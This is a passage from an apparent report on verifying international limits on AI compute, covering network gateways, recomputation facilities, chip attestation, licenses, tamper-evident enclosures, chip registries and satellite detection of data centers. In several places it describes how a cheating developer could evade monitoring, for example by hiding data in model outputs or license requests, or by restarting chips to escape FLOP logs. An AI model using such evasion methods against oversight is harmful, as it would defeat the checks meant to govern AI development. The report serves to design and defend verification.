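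Packets also have headers, which contain addresses and other technical details. Some header fields can hold arbitrary values, so the gateway would overwrite them to stop a cheater from using them to get a message past the audit. It would also release packets on a fixed schedule, because a cheater could encode a message in the gaps between them.

Neither side would trust a gateway built by the other, because the developer's device might skip some traffic and the verifier's might send out secrets. Examining the gateway's chips would not resolve these suspicions. Cankaya's overview quotes a review of thirty years of work on nuclear inspection equipment, which concluded that there is no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

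The design gets around this by having each side's processors check the other's. It relies on passive splitters, pieces of fused glass fiber that send copies of a light signal down two paths. They contain no electronics, so both sides can inspect them. The verifier's processor computes the hashes. The developer computes the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and uses a splitter to confirm that nothing else went to the verifier. The developer's equipment then passes the hashes on at regular intervals to remove any message hidden in their timing. The verifier uses another splitter to confirm that they arrived unaltered.

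The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite header fields, and neither side may control them. Each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two. The result is random as long as at least one side chose its number at random.

A tap at the edge of a data center is meant to stop the developer from getting the results of forbidden computing out, though it does not prevent the computing itself. The verifier can demand that declared work account for any outgoing data. The largest remaining gap is in the outputs of language models. Rerunning a computation may give a slightly different result, and if the verifier has to tolerate such differences, a cheater can hide data in them. The paper estimates that a cheater could hide about 0.1 bit per token (a word or part of a word). With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that is 40 megabits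 a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

This is a worst case, in which the cheater controls every output of a fully used site. But some valuable results, such as a few pages describing a better training method, are much smaller than a model and could leak through a far narrower channel. The paper acknowledges that secret computing with a tiny output needs other defenses. The design also assumes that inspectors have found every other way data could leave the building, including radio signals and power lines, and it does not limit hidden messages coming in. Nobody has yet tested the complete device.

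It is harder to draw a boundary around training than around inference. A few hundred chips can serve a model on their own, so inspectors could draw a boundary around each group of that size, but a large training run needs one around the whole cluster. If a developer splits the run between data centers, the links carry too much data to record in full, so Cankaya suggests sampling them at random. Taps inside a cluster would also produce too much data to record in full. Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds.

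### A sealed facility for the secrets

The facility that repeats the computation has to handle the material the developer wants to protect. Shavit proposed a "trusted cluster" with no outside connection. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier supplies and operates the machines so it can trust their results. The developer guards the room, supervises the operators and controls what leaves.

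Cankaya's overview calls for at least three small clusters from separate suppliers, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster receives the same records and produces its own verdict, and a verdict leaves the room only if they all match.

Heavy computation needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to trust fully. In Cankaya's design, a simple trusted device gives such a chip the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed result, so a sabotaged chip cannot fake a match.

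Nuclear inspectors have used a similar device, an "information barrier" that measures a warhead's radiation and shows them only whether it passed. The AI version is much more demanding because it has to run changing programs on large amounts of data. It also has to limit leaks more strictly than the network gateway, because a few leaked bits might reveal something valuable to a rival. Even a deliberate malfunction can signal one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on a maximum number of faults.

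Cankaya leaves open whether each data center should have its own facility or data centers should share a few. If each has its own, the developer's data never leaves the building, but guards have many sealed rooms to protect. Shared facilities would be easier to guard, but the developer would have to send its secrets to them.

### When repeated computations do not match

AI chips round after almost every operation, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). The order of additions depends on the type of chip, the software, and the batch size (the number of requests the chip processes together). When a verifier repeats an honest developer's computation, the result may therefore not match the developer's record.

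If 0.1 percent of honest records failed for this reason, 3,200 checks would produce about three false alarms on average. A developer that had falsified 0.1 percent of its records would trigger about the same number of alarms. Allowing larger differences would remove the false alarms but make cheating easier to hide.

Statistical methods allow a repeated computation to differ from the original and test whether the difference is plausible. DiFR, published by Karvonen and colleagues in 2025, saves time by feeding a finished answer through the model all at once instead of generating it again token by token. According to Cankaya's overview, DiFR can reveal whether the developer secretly ran a compressed version of the declared model. The 0.1-bit estimate above comes from related 2025 work by Rinberg and colleagues, who reduced the space for hidden data in outputs by a factor of more than 200 but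 could not eliminate it.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, June 2026) showed that inference can usually be repeated exactly. Cankaya ran models from five developers on rented Nvidia chips with unmodified software. When he kept the chip type, software, number format, batch size and division of work the same, the results matched to the last bit, even on different physical chips in different companies' data centers. Some models compressed to whole-number weights were exceptions because their software added the results of parallel calculations in whatever order they finished.

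Most of these conditions stay fixed while a model serves customers, but the batch size changes, so the developer has to record it as one extra whole number for each pass through the model. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, and used it to reproduce a complete pass through a small model, Qwen 3 4B, bit for bit. So a verifier could repeat a computation without owning the developer's type of chip. However, the method is slow, and an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues estimated that imitating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as using one.

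*Signed but Steerable* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that turn text into lists of numbers for search engines. Repeated runs gave identical results, but changing the batch size altered them slightly in PyTorch, a common software library. With other software, the results didn't change with batch size but differed between two families of processor.

None of these experiments involved training, which is harder to repeat. A large run coordinates thousands of chips and a complicated supply of data, and each step starts from the result of the last, so small differences can grow. Checkpoints limit this growth because the verifier restarts each segment from the recorded weights. Baker and colleagues report that in some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments, the differences due to hardware were small compared with the signs of cheating. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't replace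 a test on a large modern run.

One reader of Cankaya's draft objected that exact repetition would require developers to freeze or rebuild all their software, which would slow honest work and push developers toward unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that inference software already gives repeatable results, and that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made its own code repeatable to help keep training stable. The reader accepted the point for inference but not for training. Cankaya suggests verifying inference first and auditing finished models until training can be verified too. If he is right, inspectors could confirm a complete pause in training sooner than they could confirm that permitted training stays below a cap.

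### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove cryptographically that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data in it. It would make the sealed facility unnecessary, but producing the proof takes far more computing than the computation itself. Cankaya's overview cites zkLLM, a system that took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The pass itself takes about 5×10^13 FLOP, which the same chip could finish in about half a second, so the proof takes nearly 2,000 times as long.

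Proving only a random sample of requests could make this practical for inference. The overview calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 0.028 percent of requests broke the rules. The overview estimates that each proof would take ten times as long for a model 100 times as large, but it extrapolates from much smaller models.

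Training would be much harder to prove. Suppose a developer trains a model of the same 13-billion-parameter size on 2 trillion tokens, in 500,000 steps of 4 million tokens each. Each step includes about 2,000 passes of the length that zkLLM proved, so proving one step's passes would take an A100 about 18 days. Proving 3,200 randomly chosen steps would take about 58,000 chip-days, roughly four times as many as the whole training run, and would still leave out the calculations that adjust the weights.

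Zero-knowledge proofs also work with whole numbers, so they cover a slightly different computation from the one the chips performed. Including the exact rounding would take even more computing power, and Cankaya describes this as an open problem. He treats the proofs as a fallback in case they come to need less computing power.

### Combining the evidence

Baker and colleagues organize the available methods into six layers. Each layer could detect every kind of violation by itself if it worked fully. The table shows what each would contribute at a known data center.

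| Layer | How it could reveal false declarations | How it could reveal unrecorded work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions built into chips | Chips sign reports of what they ran | Reports are missing or leave chip time unexplained | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Traffic does not fit the declared program | Some traffic has no declared source | Links between chips are hard to tap, and nobody has solved the analysis |
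| Sensors and recomputation | Repeated samples do not match | Chip time does not add up | Measurements are imprecise |
| Whistleblowers | Employees report false records | Employees report hidden runs | A small, loyal group may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Employees' accounts contradict the records | Employees' accounts contradict one another | Employees may lie convincingly |
| Intelligence agencies | Spies or intercepted messages expose the lie | The same sources expose the run | Results are uncertain and hard to share |

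Combining layers helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two layers each miss one violation in five, and their failures are unrelated, only one violation in 25 will get past both. The network taps and the sensors are less independent than they appear in the table, because verifiers would probably analyze the data from both in the same kind of trusted cluster. A flaw in that design could defeat both layers.

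Employees provide a more independent check on the technical methods, because some of them would have to know if the developer faked records or tampered with meters. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 people on its Gemini models. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers regularly send employees to a nearby building secured by the verifier, where they could report violations. If everyone goes, the employer cannot tell who reported something.

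Governments could set up interviews and whistleblower programs with little preparation, whereas Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could evade the technical layers until much more research is done. But a developer that automates its research needs fewer people, so it has fewer potential witnesses. Interviews and whistleblower programs may therefore lose some of their value before the technical layers can replace them.

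## What could the chips themselves measure, report or block?

Unlike power meters, network taps and recomputation, which all work from outside the AI chip, an on-chip mechanism could count operations directly instead of estimating them. Some designs could also stop a forbidden run. But the verifier would depend on a device that the prover owns, keeps in its own building and may have designed.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes four things hardware mechanisms could do: report what went into a training run, show which chips are connected to one another, confirm where a chip is, and disable chips whose owner has no license. All four work best if a chip can prove its identity.

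### Attestation

Nvidia's H100 already has the parts that attestation needs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes them, drawing on a 2024 RAND report by Kulp and colleagues. The process has roughly four steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip and keeps a list of the matching public keys.
2. When the chip starts, it loads its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) only if the firmware carries the manufacturer's signature. A counter that can only go up prevents the owner from loading an older version.
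3. The chip signs a report on its identity and firmware.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the list of public keys.

A valid report shows that a genuine chip started up with approved firmware, but not what the chip computed afterwards. The verifier also has to trust that nobody has extracted the key, that the firmware has no exploitable flaws, and that the manufacturer lists only real chips. If the manufacturer added an ordinary computer's key to the list, that computer could pass for an AI chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests that every party monitoring the factory publish its own list, so that outsiders can compare the lists.

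A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that shields a program and its data from the rest of the machine, including the owner's operating system. It can extend attestation from the firmware to the computation. Petrie and Aarne describe a system by the company EQTY Lab in which keys in the server's main processor and its AI chip sign a record of the software loaded at the start. A temporary key signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the developer's full logs can confirm that the logs match the signatures. For a small, fixed task, such as a safety test, this kind of attestation could prove which program ran and what result it gave without revealing the model.

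The proof covers only work done inside the environment. The owner can run other software outside it, and those chip-hours have no signed record. The verifier would need compute accounting to notice the missing hours.

A large training run is harder to attest because it uses thousands of chips. Each chip seems to be doing ordinary multiplication, and only the traffic between chips shows that they are training one model. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported that Nvidia's early version of the technology protected a single server but not several together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation of chips would do more. A year later, Ansari still thought the technology better suited to limited tasks on one chip than to a full training run. Protecting a whole rack of 72 chips would help, but the 29,000-chip run in the earlier example would fill about 400 such racks, and the signed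 record would also have to cover the links between racks.

According to the RAND report, these protections also do not secure the chip against someone with physical access to it. Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where customers rent a chip over the internet and never touch it. Researchers have also broken similar protections without opening the chip. Ansari's examples include Foreshadow, Plundervolt and SGAxe, three attacks on Intel's version.

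### Where is the chip?

A location check needs little more than attestation and a clock. A landmark, which is a server at a known location, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs and returns. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the landmark. The owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer.

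Brass and Aarne, who studied this method in 2024, estimated that a network of several dozen landmarks would cost less than $1 million to set up and run over several years, according to Ansari. The method can usually identify only the country a chip is in, though a landmark close to the chip could locate it much more precisely. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the chip measure the delays itself and report only that it is in a permitted area.

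*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies theft of the chip's private key as the main danger to location checks. Anyone with the key could put an ordinary computer near the landmark to answer in the chip's place while the chip was used elsewhere. If a chip stops answering, the verifier learns that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

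Location checks would help most in tracing exported chips, where a rough location is often enough. To enforce a compute cap, inspectors also need to know what chips in permitted places are doing.

### Limits on the links between chips

Training requires much more communication between chips than inference does. Kulp and colleagues use this difference in a proposal they call the "fixed set", in which a chip could exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips, known as a pod. All its other connections would be slow. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, once asked for comments on a limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod. An H100 chip can exchange data with its neighbors at up to 900 gigabytes per second.

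Scher and Thiergart give an example in which a pod of 128 chips shares a link to the outside world that carries 1 gigabyte per second. If each chip produces 2,000 tokens a second for customers, and each token takes up 200 bytes with its packaging, the pod sends out about 51 megabytes a second, or 5 percent of the link's capacity. If many such pods were instead training a model with 100 billion parameters, at 2 bytes per parameter, each full exchange of updates would be 200 gigabytes and take more than three minutes. A conventional training run makes such an exchange after every batch, so the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting.

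Inspectors could enforce the limit from outside by controlling the cables and network equipment. Scher and Thiergart think this would require only small changes to existing technology and no access to the developer's code. Chips could also enforce the limit themselves by encrypting everything they send, so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the high-speed traffic of an H100 would take the equivalent of about 3 percent of its computing power. The verifier could also use this method to learn which chips had formed a cluster.

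Newer training methods make the bandwidth limit less effective because they exchange updates less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a training run whose participants synchronized only once every 38 minutes. If developers could train the 100-billion-parameter model this way, a 200-second exchange would take up less than a tenth of the time. It is unclear whether such methods can match the best conventional training, but Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term usefulness of bandwidth limits "increasingly questionable".

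### Operating licenses

An operating license is a message that the regulator signs and the chip checks. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a version that manufacturers could deliver in a firmware update. Each license is a small file that names one chip, has its own serial number and permits a certain number of clock cycles. The paper's example permits 10^15 cycles, about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second.

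When the chip starts, it checks for a license that carries the regulator's signature and the chip's identity number. The license's serial number must be higher than any the chip has already accepted, so the owner cannot use a license twice. The chip records the serial number, counts down the licensed cycles as it works, and stops at zero until it gets another license. It doesn't need an internet connection, because the owner can transfer the license file by any route. In a variant by Kulp and colleagues, a chip without a valid license slows to 1 percent of its normal performance instead of stopping.

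The design needs signed firmware, protection against reinstalling older versions, and a small memory that the owner cannot alter. Nvidia's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, although the memory may have little free space. A chip without such memory could instead produce a random number each time it starts and wait for a license that contains it.

A license measured in clock cycles tracks how long a chip has run, so it can't distinguish training from inference. It is more useful when combined with audits. Petrie and Aarne suggest making renewal depend on evidence that the chip's past work followed the rules. A developer that stopped cooperating would then be unable to use its chips once the current licenses expired, unless it had stockpiled licenses. Shorter licenses would strengthen this threat, but they would also do more damage if an honest owner couldn't renew in time.

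Scher and colleagues raise two objections to firmware-based tracking that also apply here. Owners can decline the update, and the security of current chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of buying more chips or keeping the warranty. That could persuade a cloud company, but it would have little effect on a government that makes its own chips.

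### Thousands of locks on one chip

An attacker may need to defeat a firmware lock in only one place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes making attacks harder by scattering thousands of small license-checking circuits across the chip. Each would control a simple but essential operation, such as sending data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the ordinary circuits beside them.

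Each block has an allowance of zero when it powers on. It generates a 128-bit random number, which the owner sends to the license issuer. The license is the issuer's signature on that number, and the block checks it with a public key built into its wiring. The block contains no private key for an attacker to extract.

Checking the signature takes about 9,000 logic gates. Petrie estimates that the whole block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use 400 million, or 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari considers the budget tight, because protection against side-channel attacks and voltage glitching takes extra space. But blocks ten times as large would still take up only about 5 percent of the chip.

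The random numbers in license requests could be used to smuggle data past a site's network taps, because an inspector cannot tell whether the bits are random or contain a hidden message. Petrie estimates that each request would send out about 10 kilobytes per chip. At a site with 100,000 chips and daily licenses, that is about a gigabyte a day. Smuggling out a terabyte model at that rate would take nearly three years, though smaller secrets would take far less time.

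Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret, privately run project with about $1 billion from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats defending against a government that openly attacks its own chips as a more ambitious goal. Such a government could try laser glitching, focused-ion-beam editing, cryptographic attacks or interference with the chip's manufacture.

### The guarantee processor

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would measure, report and block in one device. Petrie and colleagues propose putting a small "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything connected to it, and sealing both in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could read the data and instructions going in and out, encrypt the chip's traffic and sign statements about its work. The owner could use it simply to produce evidence, or the parties to an agreement could program it to block forbidden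 work. Updating its rules would require signatures from an agreed number of governments.

H100s already contain performance counters that record floating-point operations, memory use and traffic, but Nvidia built them for debugging. The owner can access them through the firmware, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a check on a dishonest owner. A separate guarantee processor could check the AI chip's results by repeating a random part of the work. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about as much processing power as one of the 192 computing units in an Nvidia Blackwell chip.

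The most promising place for outside developers to build a verification mechanism may be the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Data center operators can replace the card without waiting for a new AI chip. However, the card can monitor only the data that passes through it, whereas a processor built into the AI chip would have better access to the data and would be harder to bypass.

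### How a chip would report its share of a run

In Petrie and Aarne's example, chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. The final result took 3,000 operations. But if each chip kept only a running total and added any total that arrived with new data, chip A would add 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000.

To avoid this, each guarantee processor keeps a log with a separate entry for every chip that contributed to its data, and attaches the log to whatever it sends. The receiving processor copies any entries it lacks. If both logs have an entry for the same chip, it keeps the higher number instead of adding the two. The table shows the example with one more exchange added.

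| Event | Log at chip A | Log at chip B | Operations behind the newest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | empty | 2,000 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000 | 2,000 |
| B performs 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A performs 500 more | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,000; B: 1,000 | 3,500 |
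| A sends its result to B | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | A: 2,500; B: 1,000 | 3,500 |

In the 29,000-chip run, each chip would perform about 3.5×10^21 FLOP over 100 days. The finished model would come with a log of 29,000 entries, one per chip, that add up to 10^26 FLOP. At 28 bytes per entry, the log would be smaller than a megabyte, or about 30 megabytes for a million chips. The processors could then sign a statement that the run used less than, say, 2×10^26 FLOP, without revealing the exact total or the number of chips.

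Petrie and colleagues propose using these signed statements for compute accounting too. The guarantee processors could confirm which chips were idle, so the verifier would not have to guess how efficiently the developer's code ran.

Restarting a chip erases its memory and begins a new log, so a developer could try to evade the count by saving a half-trained model, restarting the chips and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. In Petrie and Aarne's design, the processor therefore records a hash of any data that comes from outside, and the developer must either have an auditor confirm what the data is or show that it existed some time ago. They calculate that with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a three-month delay, reaching 10^27 FLOP in stages would take at least 30 months. An honest developer with fresh data would face the same three-month delay unless an auditor had examined the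 data.

The method also misses some computation. If a chip generates a thousand attempts at a training example and sends on only one, another chip's log may never include the operations used for later failed attempts. A treaty that counted all the computation used to prepare the data would need an additional record.

### Why trust a rival's chip?

All these mechanisms depend on the chip doing what its designer says it does. A government has no reason to assume that about a chip its rival designed or made. Nvidia is an American company, so Chinese inspectors might suspect that it had given American laboratories a secret way to switch off the counters. A Chinese company using the same chips might fear that they contain a hidden way to copy its data or shut down its data center. American inspectors and companies would have the same worries about Chinese chips.

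Hidden changes to a chip are difficult to find. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available techniques from design through manufacturing and concludes that none gives enough protection by itself. It covers attacks including malicious third-party designs, dopant-level Trojans and package-level die substitution. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* points out that software updates cannot repair any of these once the chip is in use. NIST's *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) finds that the risk of hidden hardware changes is greatest early in design and manufacturing, long before an inspector at a data center would see the chip.

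Ansari considers interference during manufacturing the most serious threat from a state. An attacker who opens finished chips has to repeat the work on each one, while a single change at the factory can affect a whole production run. Ilhan and colleagues recommend several layers of protection. Neutral organizations would carry out the checks, which would be strictest for the most important chips.

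Publishing the design would remove some of the suspicion. Companies are unlikely to publish the design of an entire AI chip, but a guarantee processor is much smaller and could be made from open components. Experts from both countries could study the plans, then take random processors apart and compare them with the plans. If 1 percent of the processors contained a change, examining 300 would give a 95 percent chance of picking at least one altered processor. Recognizing the change is harder, and examining more processors won't help if the altered ones look normal under the microscope.

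Petrie and Aarne also suggest installing three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, all running the same instructions. The majority result would stand, so one dishonest manufacturer could not falsify a report. They acknowledge that the extra processors might give a saboteur more ways to interrupt honest work.

Another answer is to rely less on the chip. The network gateway described earlier needs no processor that both sides trust, and power meters provide separate evidence of how hard the chips worked. To avoid detection, a chip's false report would have to be consistent with those measurements. On-chip reports could then make outside checks more precise without being the only evidence, so a hidden flaw in the chip would be much less useful to a cheater.

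### Evidence of tampering

Even an honestly made chip sits in the prover's building, where the prover could tamper with it. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures with a fine conducting mesh in the walls, whose electrical properties change if someone cuts or drills through it. Sensors would need a battery to keep working during a power cut. Cooling is also a problem, because a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, and the air or liquid that removes it has to pass through the enclosure or exchange heat at its wall. Inspectors would also have to supervise repairs, which could otherwise hide an attack.

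Chip enclosures don't have to be unbreakable if inspectors can tell afterwards that someone broke them. Ansari argues for this standard by comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors aim to detect the misuse of nuclear material. A state laboratory might be able to open a few chips without leaving a trace, but it would have to open thousands for a large training run. At a site with 100,000 chips, the odds of finding a broken enclosure are the same as those of finding false records. Ten randomly chosen enclosures would probably include one from a run of 10^26 FLOP, but for a run of 10^24 FLOP inspectors would have to examine about 1,000.

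This standard gives up part of the original idea behind FlexHEG. David Dalrymple, who conceived it, imagined chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own, so no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. He and his coauthors later concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least for early versions, because the devices would have to be almost flawless and a chip cannot detect a malicious purpose or apply a vaguely defined safety rule. Inspectors would have to visit, and would need a register of chips and owners to know where to go.

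Evidence of tampering is enough to protect a chip's reports, because a false report mainly helps a cheater who escapes notice. But it won't keep a chip switched off if a government openly leaves an agreement, since that government can expel the inspectors and break the seals. To stop the government from using the chip, the enclosure would have to disable it permanently before anyone could bypass the lock, for example with a destructive surge of voltage.

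Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat even the best enclosures available today, but say the cost of doing so per chip is hard to estimate. If it were $1,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, unlocking 29,000 chips would cost $29 million, about 3 percent of the price of the chips at the 2025 rate used earlier. That would hardly deter a government willing to abandon the agreement.

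## Could inspectors find chips and data centers that nobody declared?

Audits, network taps and on-chip mechanisms apply to chips that inspectors already know about. A developer could pass every audit at its declared sites and still train a forbidden model on undeclared capacity, meaning AI chips or data centers that it has not reported to the verifier.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that the success of verification depends on finding undeclared computing capacity. Inspectors can cut the power to a known data center whatever the cap is, but a lower cap can be exceeded with a smaller secret site, which is harder to find.

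Inspectors can look for the chips or for the buildings that house them. Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on the chips because only a few factories make them, a secret data center may be hard to detect, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many small sites.

### Following chips from the factory

A chip registry would record where each AI chip is and who owns it. In Koopmanschap and Barten's version, tracking begins when the factory makes the chip and continues through testing, packaging and installation in a monitored data center. Countries in the agreement would normally refuse to send chips or chipmaking machines to anyone outside it.

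A registry is feasible because nearly all advanced AI chips depend on the handful of suppliers named earlier. One of them, TSMC in Taiwan, also does the advanced packaging that joins the processor and its memory into one unit, at a scale no other company can match. Inspectors at its packaging plants could count most new AI chips before they ship.

Inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too, since China makes some AI chips, such as Huawei's Ascend series. Secret factories are a smaller worry for now. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly. If the cap were low enough, a cheater could use simpler chips, made in simpler factories that are easier to hide. Those factories would still be larger than the data centers that inspectors would have to find.

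For chips already in use, Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires permission to enter but no new technology. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes a similar practice in nuclear inspections. A nuclear facility gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) an itemized list of its material, which the agency compares with its own measurements to see whether any is missing. A data center operator could likewise list its chips, servers and network equipment. Krawec considers this hard to do at present because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

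Smuggling shows how many chips can go undetected when tracking is weak. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock. It would fill about 23 sites with 29,000 chips each, which is how many a site needs to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of the smuggled chips. Nobody knows what fraction of the smuggling they have exposed, but Epoch AI assumes it is probably between 10 and 80 percent.

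In one of these cases, according to press reports, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. A registry would routinely compare deliveries with installed chips for every buyer. Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing 50,000 reached China, so a discrepancy is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation.

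Fewer chips should go missing under an agreement that the US and China both supported than under American export controls. China has no reason to help enforce those controls, and selling the restricted chips is legal there. Under a joint agreement, inspectors could follow a missing shipment into the country where it disappeared, though this would help little if that country's government had taken the chips.

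### How much of the world's stock can outsiders locate?

In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to examine how many of the world's AI chips outsiders had traced. Of 20.2 million chips, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. The large data centers in Epoch AI's catalog held only 15 percent of the total.

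These figures probably count H100-equivalents rather than physical chips, because Epoch AI elsewhere estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were operating, since chips take some months to install.

Knowing who owns a chip is much less useful to an inspector than knowing where it is. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner, but owners such as Microsoft and Google have data centers in many countries and rent out much of their computing power. Its total for China also leaves out smuggled chips.

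The located share has risen quickly since the 15 percent figure. Liang (2026), *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, says Epoch AI's catalog covered about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power in July 2026, at more than 60 sites. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* gives 44 percent at 86 sites in September, and its *Methodology* gives an estimate of 46 percent by December 3, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent.

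The share tripled because researchers looked harder, which suggests that much of the remainder is uncatalogued rather than hidden. Epoch AI gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, and has covered the United States more fully than other countries. Inspectors with access to companies' records could presumably locate many more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave around a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than 30 sites of 29,000 chips each. If inspectors found 98.5 percent of a stock of 20 million, as the AI Futures Project expects under Plan A, the missing 300,000 chips could together complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about ten days.

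Inspectors could not find a secret site by subtracting the chips they have located from public estimates of the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reports that most of its estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low, and that it doesn't track the smaller manufacturers. A site with 29,000 chips would hold about 0.15 percent of the estimated 20 million chips, which is far smaller than the possible error. To notice that those chips were missing, inspectors would need the manufacturers' own production and delivery records.

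Inspectors would also benefit if chip tracking started early. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, each year of delay would multiply the untracked computing power by about 2.5. After one year of complete tracking, the registry would cover about 60 percent of all the AI computing power ever sold.

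### Satellite images and electricity records

Epoch AI's researchers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They usually begin with a clue, such as a news story or a building permit. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for newly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site in Indiana.

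They then estimate the site's power from the cooling equipment, for example by counting the fans. According to Epoch AI, an estimate of the power available for computing is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Some buildings show no obvious cooling equipment from above, including those built to Amazon's standard design, which can hold tens of thousands of chips.

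Outsiders can use such methods in China too. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier, 2026) estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI puts Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, so the Huawei site would have roughly 100,000.

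Koopmanschap and Barten examined how these signs fade as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers to remove it, although the building may cover only about 2,000 square meters. Such a site looks odd in the United States, where 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. Smaller sites use more ordinary equipment. A facility with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-meter container and uses air-conditioning units like those on 43 percent of American commercial buildings.

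Electricity records are another clue, because data centers draw a steady load day and night while most businesses use less at night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a steady load, and the US government has identified 137 of these mines. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate by Pilz and Heim that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The table shows what each method can reveal when nobody is trying to hide the site.

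| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Satellite images | Electricity records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Clearly visible | Load stands out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Usually visible, because the cooling equipment is unusually large for the building | Load is noticeable but could belong to a factory or cryptocurrency mine |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital, hotel or supermarket | Similar to a large hospital or cold store |
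| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinguishing feature | One of millions of similar customers |

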